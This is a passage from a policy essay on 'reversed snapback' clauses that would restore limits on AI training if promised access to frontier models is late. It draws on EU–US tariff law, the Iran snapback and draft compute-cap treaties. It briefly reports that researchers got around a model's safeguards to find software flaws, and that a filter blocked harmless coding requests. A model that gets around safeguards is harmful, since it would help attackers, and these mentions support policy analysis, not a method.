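| Article 3(1) | The United States fails to carry out the joint statement, undermines its aims or seems likely to do so, or circumstances change | The Commission may suspend some or all of the cuts |
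| Article 3(2) | On 31 December 2026 the United States still charges more than 15 per cent on European steel and aluminium derivatives (products made from those metals) | The Commission may restore duties on American iron, steel and aluminium |
| Article 4 | American imports surge enough to cause or threaten serious injury to European producers | The Commission may suspend some or all of the cuts |
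| Article 8 | 31 December 2029 arrives | The cuts end unless the EU passes a new law |

Article 3 allows the Commission to suspend the lower tariffs for American exporters but does not require it to. The Commission must first examine well-supported information, which may come from a member state or from Parliament. A committee of member states then considers the proposal and can block it by qualified majority. If the Commission does nothing, the lower tariffs stay in place. Iran's 2020 law was stricter because it obliged a reluctant president to act.

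The steel clause has an unusually clear test, with one number and one date, and any importer could check the result from a customs bill. But the EU was setting a deadline for a better deal than the one it had, because the United States had never promised what the clause requires. The joint statement left the American tariffs of 50 per cent on steel and aluminium in place, and the two sides agreed only to consider working together on the problem.

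The expiry date applies even if the United States has kept every promise. Unless the EU passes an extension, the old duties will return on 1 January 2030. Supply Chain Dive quotes Bernd Lange, who chairs Parliament's trade committee, calling the deal "unbalanced, unfair" and arguing that a law based on it should not last forever. The expiry date gives European negotiators a reason to reopen the terms, but it doesn't particularly reward the United States for keeping its promises before then.

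The EU has had several occasions to use its new powers. In February 2026 a temporary American surcharge on imports replaced earlier tariffs, and some European goods lost the benefit of the 15 per cent ceiling. The regulation cites this as an example of a failure that could justify suspension. Yet on 22 July, three weeks after the regulation took effect, Euronews reported that the EU would probably accept the next set of tariffs (*EU set to bow to fresh US tariffs after current regime lapses*, 2026).

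On 25 November the United States proposed another set of tariffs, this time against 14 economies it accused of producing more than markets could absorb. The rate for the EU would stay within 15 per cent, and the tariffs could not begin until after a hearing on 25 January, according to The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026). The Commission rejected the accusation and demanded that the United States respect the ceiling, HuffPost Greece reported the same day. The Commission kept the option of suspending the tariff cuts. If the new tariffs stay below the ceiling, the EU may find it hard to call them a breach.

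The steel test is likely to come sooner. The Commission had to report on American treatment of steel and aluminium derivatives by 1 December. That day, Euronews' *Will the EU stand firm as US tariff tensions escalate?* (2026) described American duties of up to 50 per cent on the metals. The Commission will be free to restore its own duties unless the rate on derivatives falls by the end of December. The United States would probably lose little, because Europe is not a major market for American steel.

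A suspension can only take back what the EU gave. This works in a trade deal where each side gives the other something of value, but it works less well in an AI agreement, because a country that gave up a training programme it could barely afford would have little to withdraw.

### Tariffs that return unless the EU acts

The closest existing arrangement to a reversed snapback is a separate EU measure from the same dispute. In July 2025, before the Turnberry meeting, the EU adopted countermeasures against American tariffs. They covered €93 billion of imports from the United States and restricted a small amount of European exports. After the deal, the EU suspended the package but did not repeal it. The suspension was due to expire on 6 August 2026 (European Commission, 2026), but on 30 July the Commission adopted a regulation to continue it.

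Had the Commission done nothing, tariffs on American goods would have begun. That default outcome is what separates this package from the other arrangements.

| Arrangement | If nobody takes a further decision | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's 2020 law | Inspections shrink once the deadline passes | The states that wanted to monitor Iran |
| Montreal Protocol, Article 5 | The shield ends at the next meeting | The developing country that reported a shortfall |
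| WTO peace clause | The immunity ends | Countries that pay farm subsidies |
| EU regulation, Article 3 | The tariff cuts continue | European producers facing American competition |
| EU regulation, Article 8 | The tariff cuts end in 2029 | American exporters |
| Suspended EU countermeasures | Tariffs begin | American exporters |

The package resembles the Iran snapback in other ways too. Its text was ready in advance, the tariffs would have added new costs for American companies as well as withdrawing a benefit, and the United States had no vote on whether they returned. But the United States had never agreed to the measure and had no chance to refuse it at the start, whereas a permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed Resolution 2231.

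The main difference is that the suspension expired on a date the EU had chosen, whether or not the United States had kept the 15 per cent ceiling, and no finding or complaint was needed. A true reversed snapback would tie the return of the restrictions to a specific promise and its due date.

The decision to keep the tariffs off was also easy to obtain. The EU renewed the suspension in early 2026 and again in July, when it was reportedly preparing to accept new American tariffs. It had reasons to hesitate before letting its own tariffs take effect, since trade between the two economies was worth more than €1.6 trillion in 2024 and Trump had already threatened European carmakers. An automatic penalty does little to help the side it protects if that side is afraid to let it take effect.

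The Iran snapback dealt with this by letting a single state, such as France, force sanctions to return, but no single EU member can force the suspended tariffs to take effect. Requiring every member's consent to each extension of the suspension would have made the threat more credible, but it would also have let one government draw all 27 members into a trade war.

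## Which restrictions could fall on leading AI developers

The UN Security Council could threaten Iran with the return of six resolutions it had written years earlier. No international limit has ever applied to the companies that train the most capable AI models, so a snapback clause would have no earlier restrictions to restore.

National and EU laws offer few restrictions that a snapback clause could copy. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, the EU's AI Act puts general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations in a special "systemic risk" category, and an order by President Biden required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26. These thresholds bring extra duties, but they don't stop a developer from training a larger model.

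Under a reversed snapback, governments would therefore have to create the restriction before they could suspend it. They would also lack the practice they had with the sanctions on Iran, which they enforced for years before lifting them. A new limit on AI training might apply for the first time in the middle of a dispute over late access.

An agreement could create the missing restriction in two ways. It could set a limit for everyone and give the leading developers a temporary exemption that lapses if promised access is late. Or it could set a compute cap that rises in steps, and withhold the next increase until that access is provided. Existing proposals contain most of the parts for both designs, but none ties a limit to an access deadline. The combinations below, including the sample clause, are new.

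### What the existing drafts limit

The most detailed draft comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that campaigns against building superintelligence. It would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations and *post-training*, meaning further training of an existing model, above 10^23. Scher and colleagues estimated that between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but developers could not make large changes to them.

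An Executive Council would run the agreement by consensus. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes it as "initially and perhaps ultimately" made up of the United States and China. Other members could suggest amendments but not vote on them. A country complaining of late access would therefore be asking the two leading states to rule against one of themselves. It also could not cite a broken promise, because the draft contains no duty to share models. Under the article on testing, governments gain access to models they did not train only if the owner grants it.

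The draft's suggested conditions for lifting the limits all concern danger. They include a long record of success in alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as people intend), agreement among experts that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse.

Finke studies such conditions in more detail. A *relaxation condition* must be met before a limit on AI development is loosened, and Finke imagines the limit rising gradually as the parties meet a series of them. The paper grades seven approaches, including a fixed time limit, an absence of AI-related incidents and progress in safety research. None of the seven involves access. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions. If the parties could not agree on conditions, they could extend the limits for two years or end them. This default seems to favour developers who want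 the limits gone, because an extension would need a fresh agreement.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a "conditional" treaty whose condition is again risk. Public AI safety institutes would audit models above a compute threshold, and governments would have to pause development of any model the institutes found unacceptably dangerous. Benefit sharing appears only as a way to attract members.

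Another draft comes closer to a promise. According to *International treaty for global compute caps*, it would have governments collaborate "in good-faith" on measures to distribute the benefits of safe AI globally, but the clause has no date or penalty. A commenter on the text still worried that the clause might put some countries off. *Treaty-Following AI* lists the continued enforcement of early benefit-sharing promises among the hurdles that agreements on advanced AI would face.

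The nearest idea to a reversed snapback is much more violent. *Tom Davidson's Shortform* suggests that American allies could hold "kill switches" and destroy data centres in the United States if it withdrew their access to AI. Davidson credits the idea to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Like a reversed snapback, it puts the loss on the side that promised access. But the allies would be reacting to a withdrawal, and they might never have a clear occasion to act if a government just kept postponing delivery.

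### An exemption that expires

Several drafts already allow some training runs to exceed the general limit. Scher and colleagues would allow larger training runs for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving cars, unless the United States or China objected. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires a two-thirds vote of a fifteen-member council for the same exceptions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reviews other proposals that would reserve the largest training runs for a joint international laboratory.

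A reversed snapback would exempt the leading developers from the general limit only as long as access deadlines are met. Suppose the general limit is 10^24 operations and an exempt company trains its models with 10^27. If its home government misses the deadline and the exemption lapses, the company may train new models with at most 10^24 operations, a thousandth of what it used before. The further a company's training exceeds the general limit, the more it stands to lose.

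That loss could be far too large for the offence. A council might hesitate to shut down most frontier training in the United States because one shipment of computing capacity was a month late, and the developers would expect this. The drafters could make the threat more believable by having the exempt company's ceiling fall in stages, for example by a factor of ten for every two months of delay.

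The exemption should not cover reporting. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, governments would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025. If leading developers' clusters were exempt from registration too, the exemption could lapse before anyone knew where their chips were.

There is also a serious safety objection. Scher and colleagues want a low limit because they think training above it could eventually lead to human extinction, and this design would exempt the companies most likely to cause that. *International Agreements on AI Safety* rejects exemptions even for an international laboratory. An expiring exemption therefore makes sense only if an agreement's members think the leading developers can safely continue for now and mainly want to stop the technology from spreading.

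The AI exemption would also resemble the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep the nuclear weapons it forbids to everyone else. But the AI exemption would end if its holders broke their promise.

### A cap that rises in steps

The stepped cap would suit an agreement that limits the leaders from the start. For example, the cap might be 10^27 operations and rise to 10^28 on 1 January 2030, but only if the parties had met the safety conditions and the access due by then had arrived. A developer whose home government was late in providing access would stay at 10^27.

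Withholding a rise in the cap is not strictly a snapback, because the restriction never goes away. The drafters could make it one by allowing each rise provisionally and restoring the old cap after a year unless the council confirmed that the developer had provided the promised access. But withholding a rise is simpler, and it doesn't force a developer to abandon a training run halfway through.

Under Finke's criteria, access could not be the only condition for raising the cap. The most important criterion is accuracy, meaning how well a condition reflects whether the risks of AI development have fallen. Delivering computing capacity to Kenya or Brazil is not evidence of that. If access alone could raise the cap, a developer could gain permission to train a dangerous model just by delivering that capacity on time. So a snapback clause should be able to hold the cap down when access is late,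 but should never raise it only because access was on time.

Finke also warns that some actors may work to keep limits in place after they stop being necessary. A recipient might do this by refusing delivery. For example, if India wanted to slow American companies, it could keep the cap in place by repeatedly finding fault with the access they offered. To prevent this, the drafters would have to treat a proper offer as delivery, even if the recipient turned it down.

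The penalty may be weaker than it looks, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the time in which better methods make up for a missed tenfold rise is

log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years.

A developer that missed a threefold rise in computation would need only one year of progress in training methods to make up for it. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research into better training methods partly for this reason. An agreement that capped only computation would still let developers use such research to get around the cap.

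A one-year delay could still matter a great deal between rivals, since Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the Americans provided access late and only American developers missed the rise, Chinese developers could overtake them. That rule would give the United States a strong reason to be on time, but it would also give China a reason to hope for delay. If the rise stopped for both countries, China would suffer for an American failure. China would then want the Americans to provide access on time, but it might well refuse to sign an agreement that made Chinese companies depend on their doing so.

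### A sample clause

The expiring exemption is closer to the Iran model, so the example uses that design. The numbers are only illustrations.

> 1. No developer may train an AI model with more than 10^26 floating-point operations. The developers in Annex A are exempt unless their exemption ends under paragraph 5.
> 2. By 1 March 2029, the home government of each exempt developer shall ensure that every state in Annex B can use the models and computing capacity that Annex C lists for it.
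> 3. If that access is late, the state awaiting it may notify the Council, attaching the proof that Annex D requires.
> 4. The Council shall vote within 60 days of the notice on a draft resolution to continue the exemption. If no member has submitted a draft by day 45, the President shall submit one.
> 5. Unless the Council adopts the draft, the exemption ends at midnight Greenwich Mean Time at the end of day 60 for every developer under that home government. Training runs already under way must stop.
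> 6. If the access arrives before the end of day 60, the exemption continues. If it arrives later, the exemption resumes ten days after delivery.

Suppose the United States has promised Kenya reserved computing capacity for running American models, and only a third of it is working by the deadline.

| Day | Date in 2029 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| | 1 March | The access deadline passes |
| 0 | 5 March | Kenya notifies the Council |
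| 45 | 19 April | No member has submitted a draft, so the President does |
| 58 | 2 May | The draft to continue the exemption fails |
| 60 | 4 May | The exemption ends at midnight |
| | 1 July | The rest of Kenya's capacity starts working |
| | 11 July | The exemption resumes |

American developers lose a little over two months of large-scale training. They can still sell their existing models, and Kenya can still use the capacity it has.

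The restriction applies to training runs already under way because developers would otherwise start their largest runs during the 60 days, and the restriction might not affect them for months. This is harsh on a company that is three weeks from finishing a run, but it also gives that company a strong reason to press its government about Kenya.

When a home government misses its deadline, paragraph 5 applies to all of its developers, including any that delivered on time. This is unfair to those that did, but it avoids the mistake of Iran's 2020 law, which put pressure on the wrong party. Penalizing one company would do little to move a government that had blocked that company's exports.

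Paragraph 6 guards against the reverse veto. If lifting the restriction required a new Security Council resolution, China could veto it and keep American developers under the limit indefinitely, even after Kenya had received everything. Once the exemption had ended, the United States would have less reason to deliver, because delivering would not bring the exemption back.

### Who votes on the exemption

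The sample clause doesn't specify which council votes. If it were the UN Security Council, the draft to continue the exemption would need nine votes and no veto. The United States could vote for it and lobby the other members, but China, France, Russia or the United Kingdom could each veto it, and the limit would then apply to American developers. If a Chinese developer's access was late, the United States could use its veto in the same way against China.

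As with the Iran clause, the Council could adopt this one only if neither the United States nor China vetoed it. Once it was adopted, neither could repeal it alone. Whether they agreed would depend on what they got in return.

A permanent member of the Security Council could use this clause to hurt a competitor, a danger that was smaller with the Iran clause. China competes directly with American AI companies and would gain from stopping their training, whatever it thought of Kenya's complaint. In the example, once any state in Annex B filed a valid notice, however trivial, China could veto the resolution needed to keep the restrictions from taking effect. The United States would have the same temptation with Chinese developers. The proof required for a notice therefore matters much more than it did in Resolution 2231, where a participant's belief was enough.

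A treaty could give the vote to a body of its own.

| Voting body | Needed to continue the exemption | Smallest opposition that can end it |
|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | Nine of fifteen votes and no veto | One permanent member |
| Council of the United States and China | Both votes | The rival alone |
| Fifteen-member treaty council with a two-thirds rule | Ten votes | Six members |
| The same council with a majority rule | Eight votes if all members take part | Eight members |

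The two-member council in the draft by Scher and colleagues would give recipients no vote, so Kenya's remedy would depend on whether China wanted to hurt the United States. If both countries missed their deadlines, they could agree to continue each other's exemptions.

The fifteen-member council comes from the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, which gives five seats to the Security Council's permanent members and ten to elected states. Each member has one vote, and none has a veto. If the draft's two-thirds rule for exceptions also applied here, China would need the support of five other members to end an American exemption. This protects the United States against a rival acting alone, but Kenya would have to find six members willing to anger Washington. The United States could also offer some of them better access in exchange for their votes.

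The same draft also has a default that works the other way, in developers' favour. If its agency doesn't respond within 30 days to a report of a planned training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, the run counts as approved, although the agency can ask for more time. Both drafts also let the agency's head tighten the limits in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Both drafts therefore use short deadlines with automatic results, but neither applies one when a developer is late in keeping a promise.

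A treaty council is also weaker because its members can leave. Finke recommends four months' notice. If the United States gave notice on the day Kenya complained, the restriction would bind its developers for only about two months before the withdrawal took effect. Scher and colleagues require twelve months' notice, which would leave about ten months of restriction, and they would also require the departing country to remove or disable its large chip clusters. A Security Council resolution has no withdrawal clause, so a reversed snapback would be strongest there, but a leading state would probably accept that option last.

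### Training, deployment and chips

The restrictions that could return include a cap on training, limits on chip purchases, and limits on *deployment*, meaning the supply of AI models to users.

| Restriction | Who has to comply | Who else loses | Who could apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training | Developers | Users waiting for better models | Mainly the home government |
| Limit on deployment | Developers and the cloud companies that carry their services | Customers | Any government, within its own market |
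| Limit on chip purchases | Chip sellers, developers and data-centre owners | Other buyers of AI chips in the same country | Governments along the supply chain |

A cap on training would fall mostly on two countries. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. A training cap fits late access best because developers could keep serving customers, including the state that complained. Its weakness is that most of the data centres are in the territory of the government that missed the deadline.

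A limit on deployment would not have that weakness, because a group of importing countries could shut a late developer out of their own markets without asking its home government. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes something similar, in which a coalition would restrict imports of AI services from countries that refuse to join. Although that proposal targets non-members, the coalition could apply the same import rule to a member that was late with access.

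A country that banned a developer's sales over a missed access deadline would give up some of the AI it already had. In Kenya, hospitals and businesses might lose a service they relied on because the government was still waiting for another. An importing country could reduce this harm by banning only new contracts, or by exempting the access that the agreement promised. A ban on sales also would not necessarily end the developer's technical lead, because the developer could keep using its best models internally, for example to speed up its own research.

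Chip purchases come closest to having a ready-made baseline. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, an international technical body would by default approve chip sales between members and refuse sales to non-members. A reversed snapback could move a home government that missed its deadline from the approved group to the refused one. The refusal rules would already apply to other countries, so officials would have experience with them.

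This restriction would also give some power to states that have no leading developer. Scher and colleagues note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and that the Dutch company ASML alone makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. But Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips, and China has an emerging supply chain of its own. A limit that depended on foreign factories would therefore hurt American developers more than Chinese ones.

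A ban on buying new chips would also work slowly, because the developer would still have the chips in its data centres, which typically last a few years. In the Kenyan example, a two-month ban might do little more than delay some deliveries. A two-year ban would be far more serious, because rivals would by then be training on newer hardware.

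## Deciding that an access deadline has been missed

Under the sample clause, when Kenya gives notice that promised access is late, it must attach proof. Kenya can prove this only if the agreement specifies what it should have received. During 2026, the United States restricted foreign access to its best AI models several times, and its allies had little basis for a formal complaint because nobody had promised them anything specific by a fixed date.

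### The American disputes of 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 was meant for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Only a small group of partners in a programme called Project Glasswing could use it to defend software against attack. Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

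The leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, met in France the following week. Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026) reported in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*, citing diplomatic sources, that delegates had discussed exempting a few "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies, from the ban. The report mentioned no deadline, and one source expected no public statement. The EU wanted access to Mythos to study its implications, and no European bank could yet use it. The talks concerned only a possible scheme, so no ally could later accuse Washington of breaking a promise.

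The government lifted its controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 returned only for some American organisations. Anthropic said it was working with the government to restore access for its other partners, including foreign ones, but gave no date.

The phrase "trusted partners" also appears in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House executive order of 2 June. The order called for a voluntary framework in which developers could give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before other partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. In July CNBC reported that the government was in fact deciding who got new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin (2026) noted in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the White House still called participation voluntary.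 Quartz (2026), also citing CNBC, described a new programme, "Gold Eagle", under which companies would need Washington's approval before bringing partners into a launch.

Leading companies agreed to the framework at a White House meeting on 4 August, but the government did not plan to publish it (Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026)). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk, and that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. A foreign government could hardly prove that Washington had wrongly left it off an unpublished list of trusted partners.

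The third dispute involved the UK's AI Security Institute, which had tested leading models before their release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that the institute has no legal power to demand models and relies on the companies' goodwill. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed the decision (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026).

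| Dispute | What was on offer | Date set for access | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 talks in June | Possible access for "trusted partners" | None | In August, unclear whether any foreign government could qualify |
| Foreign partners waiting for Mythos | Wider access "as quickly as possible" | None | In November, vetted organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2 |
| Control of partner lists in July | A voluntary framework for developers | None for partners; the government's review lasts up to 30 days | Framework agreed but unpublished |
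| British testing in September and October | Early access by custom | None | Restored, with no legal right to it |

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the British interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between the two newspaper reports. Counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1 to the reported reversal gives 40 days. A treaty that tolerated 30 days of delay would have excused the American government under the 17-day count and penalised it under the 40-day count. The reversal also only allowed companies to share their models early, without requiring them to.

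### What an access promise must specify

Nobody can prove that access promised "as quickly as possible" is late. China's offer had the same weakness in June, when its foreign minister, Wang Yi, said Beijing was "accelerating the establishment" of a global AI cooperation organisation (Stan, 2026, *China pitches free AI for the developing world as the G7 debates*). Beijing announced the organisation a month later, but if it had taken two years, no country could have shown it was late.

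A date alone is not enough either, because developers keep releasing new models. A treaty that promised Mythos 5 by name in June would have been two versions out of date by late November. The drafters could instead set a maximum delay behind the best model, for example 90 days after any outside customer first uses it. For Mythos 5.1, released to selected partners on 1 September, the deadline would have been 30 November. If the 90 days ran from general release, a developer could supply favoured American companies for a year before the 90 days even began. The rule would still not cover a model that a developer used only internally.

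The term "best model" is also ambiguous. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model with different safeguards, so a developer could supply Fable and say it had kept its promise. Even Fable's users sometimes got answers from an older model, Opus 4.8, because after the June dispute Anthropic added a filter that more often blocked harmless requests during routine coding and sent them to Opus instead. The agreement would need to specify which safeguards apply and how many ordinary requests the developer may refuse or divert.

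The amount and the price matter as much. When Fable 5 returned, many subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, and after that they had to use separate credits. So the terms of access changed within a week although the model remained available. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a starting price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, where a token is a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. If Kenyan organisations used 10 billion input tokens and 2 billion output tokens a month, they would pay

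10,000 × $8 + 2,000 × $40 = $160,000 a month.

Without a price limit, the developer could offer the full amount at ten times that price and claim to have delivered.

The agreement also has to name the users. Before the June order, Anthropic had announced that it was extending Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries, but a government's access does not help a bank or hospital that isn't on the list. Conditions of use can also exclude users. Mythos customers must by default let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, and a foreign security agency might refuse to let an American company store its questions about weaknesses in its country's power grid. If the treaty did not mention data storage, the two governments could disagree about whether the United States had made a proper offer.

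No existing agreement appears to contain a promise this detailed. An entry for Kenya with invented numbers, in Annex C of the sample clause, might read as follows.

> From 1 March 2029, the 40 Kenyan organisations on the attached list can use each exempt developer's most capable model no later than 90 days after any outside customer first uses it. Together they can process 10 billion input tokens and 2 billion output tokens a month. They pay no more than American customers and get the same safeguards, speed and data rules. The service works at least 99 per cent of the time each month.

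Invoices and usage records would settle most disputes about this text. Quality is harder to check, because a developer could secretly supply a weaker model under the same name. Inspectors could send the same few hundred tasks through a Kenyan account and an American one and compare the scores. They would have trouble comparing the most sensitive abilities, since the US executive order classifies the government's own testing of models' cyber capabilities.

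### When the government forbids a willing developer

In June Anthropic wanted to serve its foreign customers, but the US government forbade it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the company complied but disagreed, and that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. If an access deadline had fallen that week, the US government would have caused the breach.

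The British case is less clear. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic declined to submit the model. A later Politico report made it seem that the company was following the US government's wishes. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, an official told Politico that American review came first "with every new frontier model". But this was a request, and the executive order disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing, so on paper Anthropic could have refused.

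The Commerce Department lifted the June controls on Anthropic's advanced AI models after 18 days, but reserved the right to reimpose licensing if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments or circumstances changed (Cyber Security News (2026)). Those commitments included reporting security risks and working with the government on how to release future models. OpenAI also received a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan (2026), *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The law firm Ropes & Gray had warned that the voluntary framework could "harden into de facto compliance expectations" (*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026)).

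The Commerce Department's letter partly resembles a reversed snapback, because it threatens a leading developer with the return of restrictions. But the department would have to decide to reimpose them, and it would be punishing Anthropic for failing the American government. Foreign customers could then lose access again.

If Kenya had to prove who was at fault, the developer's home government could avoid blame by informally discouraging the export. The agreement should therefore hold that government responsible for the result. Access is late if the listed Kenyan organisations cannot use the model, whether an official banned or discouraged the export or the company preferred other customers. A government that accepted this duty would need some way to make a developer deliver, through a contract or a new law. It could also pay another developer to supply a comparable model.

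Fault could still affect who pays for the breach. Suppose a developer has opened the Kenyan accounts and is waiting only for its own government to grant an export permit. If the developer loses its exemption from the training limit, it could claim compensation from that government. It should still lose the exemption, because otherwise a developer that disliked the deal could quietly ask its government to forbid delivery.

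### Who starts the clock

Resolution 2231 let any one participant state start the Iran snapback by notifying the Security Council. An AI agreement could likewise let one state start its snapback by filing a complaint. It could instead require a finding by a technical body, or treat the deadline as missed unless someone certifies that the developer provided the promised access.

| Trigger | Risk of abuse | Risk of blockage | Likely error |
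|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint by one state | High: a state can complain to win other concessions | Low, though a dependent state may be afraid to complain | Blaming the developer for a local fault |
| Finding by a technical body | Lower, if no government controls the staff | High: governments can withhold appointments, money or data | Missing a breach because the evidence is secret or slow to arrive |
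| Deadline passes without a certificate | Moderate: a recipient can refuse to sign for a proper delivery | Blocking the certifier hurts the side that promised access | Penalising a delivery because the paperwork is late |

A state can complain quickly and without anyone's approval, but it may be wrong. For example, if a cable fails in Mombasa, Kenyan hospitals lose the model just as they would if an American company had cut them off. The Iran case showed how governments can dispute whether a complaint is valid when no one is responsible for ruling on it. A rival such as China could also encourage a weak complaint.

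The opposite problem gets less attention. A state that depends on American models may be afraid to complain. The British institute relied on the goodwill of the companies it would have had to accuse, and after a public quarrel they might have withheld the next model as well. Kenya would find it even harder to protest.

A technical body could answer narrow questions, such as whether 40 accounts worked on 1 March, better than diplomats could. It would need guaranteed access. The British institute has some of the world's best testers, but it could not have examined Mythos 5.1 without the company's consent. The body would also need members, and states could block appointments, as Russia and China did when they rejected every nominee for the UN panel on Iran.

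Requiring a certificate puts the burden of proof on the side that holds the records. The United States and its developers know how many tokens they have supplied to Kenya, so they can prove delivery more easily than Kenya can prove non-delivery. If they keep inspectors out, they get no certificate, and the deadline counts as missed. An American government would therefore have a reason to help the inspectors.

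China would have a reason to obstruct the inspectors who certify deliveries. It could make an American delivery look late by blocking appointments to the certifying body. The agreement could reduce this risk by keeping inspectors in office until they are replaced and by accepting either a receipt signed by Kenya or a certificate from the inspectors as proof of delivery. Kenya could not demand concessions from the United States by refusing to sign, since the inspectors could certify the delivery anyway. To make a delivery look late, China would have to stop the inspectors and also persuade Kenya not to sign.

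This last design seems the best of the three, and it fits the sample clause with little change. Annex D would require proof only that a public register contained neither document on the due date. A ten-day grace period would allow for lost paperwork. The official who keeps the register could send the notice automatically, so that a nervous recipient such as Kenya would not have to make an accusation, although Kenya would also lose the chance to bargain before the clock starts. The United States could still press Kenya to sign for a service that barely works, so the inspectors should be able to challenge a receipt.

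### When a model is too dangerous to share

A developer may have a good reason to miss a deadline. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If a recipient's systems are insecure, a thief could use the recipient's access to attack hospitals or banks elsewhere. The American government also sensibly argued in September that it should go first so it could secure its own systems before partners received the models. An agreement that forced delivery regardless of such risks would be reckless, and the leading states would not sign it.

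But if a home government can judge the danger for itself, it never has to provide the promised access. It could announce a secret concern on 28 February and miss the 1 March deadline without penalty. The ban in June provides some evidence for both sides. The government imposed it after Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic says that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. This suggests that the ban did little to keep the capability from attackers. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the pause led to a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases.

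An outside review could separate serious concerns from excuses. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong. CAISI is independent of Anthropic but not of the American government, so Kenya would hardly regard it as neutral in a dispute with that government. A small panel with members from several countries would be more convincing. The British institute could supply some members, since it helped test Fable's safeguards before the June launch. The United States might resist showing classified evidence to foreigners, and this may be the hardest part of the exception to negotiate.

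The panel would need a narrow question. Anthropic and its partners have proposed scoring a *jailbreak*, a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards, partly by how much it adds to what existing tools can do. The panel could apply the same test to access by asking whether giving this model to these users would make an attack much easier than it already is. If the answer were no, the original deadline would stand. If the panel did not answer within, for example, 30 days, the home government would have to provide access or face the notice. Otherwise the government could extend the exception by withholding evidence.

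A short extension would give the reviewers time and let the developer repair a fault. Thirty days would have covered the whole June episode. But the limit has to cover successive models together. Mythos 5.1 followed Mythos 5 after 84 days, so a government that used a 30-day extension for each new version at that pace would withhold the latest model about 36 per cent of the time. The drafters could allow one extension a year without a vote and require the Council's approval for any others.

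Kenya could meanwhile receive a substitute. Anthropic restored access to the heavily safeguarded Fable 5 worldwide while most foreign partners waited for Mythos 5. Fable might work just as well for a hospital that wants help with patient records, but it would be a poor replacement for a European bank searching its own code for weaknesses, because the safeguards block much of that work. The developer could instead run the more dangerous model itself and send the bank a list of flaws to fix. The US executive order created a clearinghouse to coordinate this kind of scanning and distribute repairs, and the same arrangement could serve foreign banks. The bank would get much of the protection without controlling the model, but it would have to show its code to an American company.

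Another useful test of good faith is whether a government treats foreign and domestic organisations equally. In September American organisations were using Mythos 5.1 while the British testers waited. If a government claims that a model is too dangerous for Kenya's central bank, the agreement could forbid the developer from supplying it to comparable American banks during the extension. Governments can vet and prosecute users more easily at home than abroad, so the reviewers could allow some difference in treatment, but the government would have to show why the Kenyan bank was a greater risk.

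## Making the restriction take effect

In the Kenyan example, the American developers' exemption ends at midnight on 4 May 2029. A company that is still running a large training run on the morning of 5 May is breaking an international agreement, but the Council that voted on the exemption has no police to stop it. Most of the data centres are in the United States, so enforcement falls first to the US government, which missed the deadline.

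### The home government's own law

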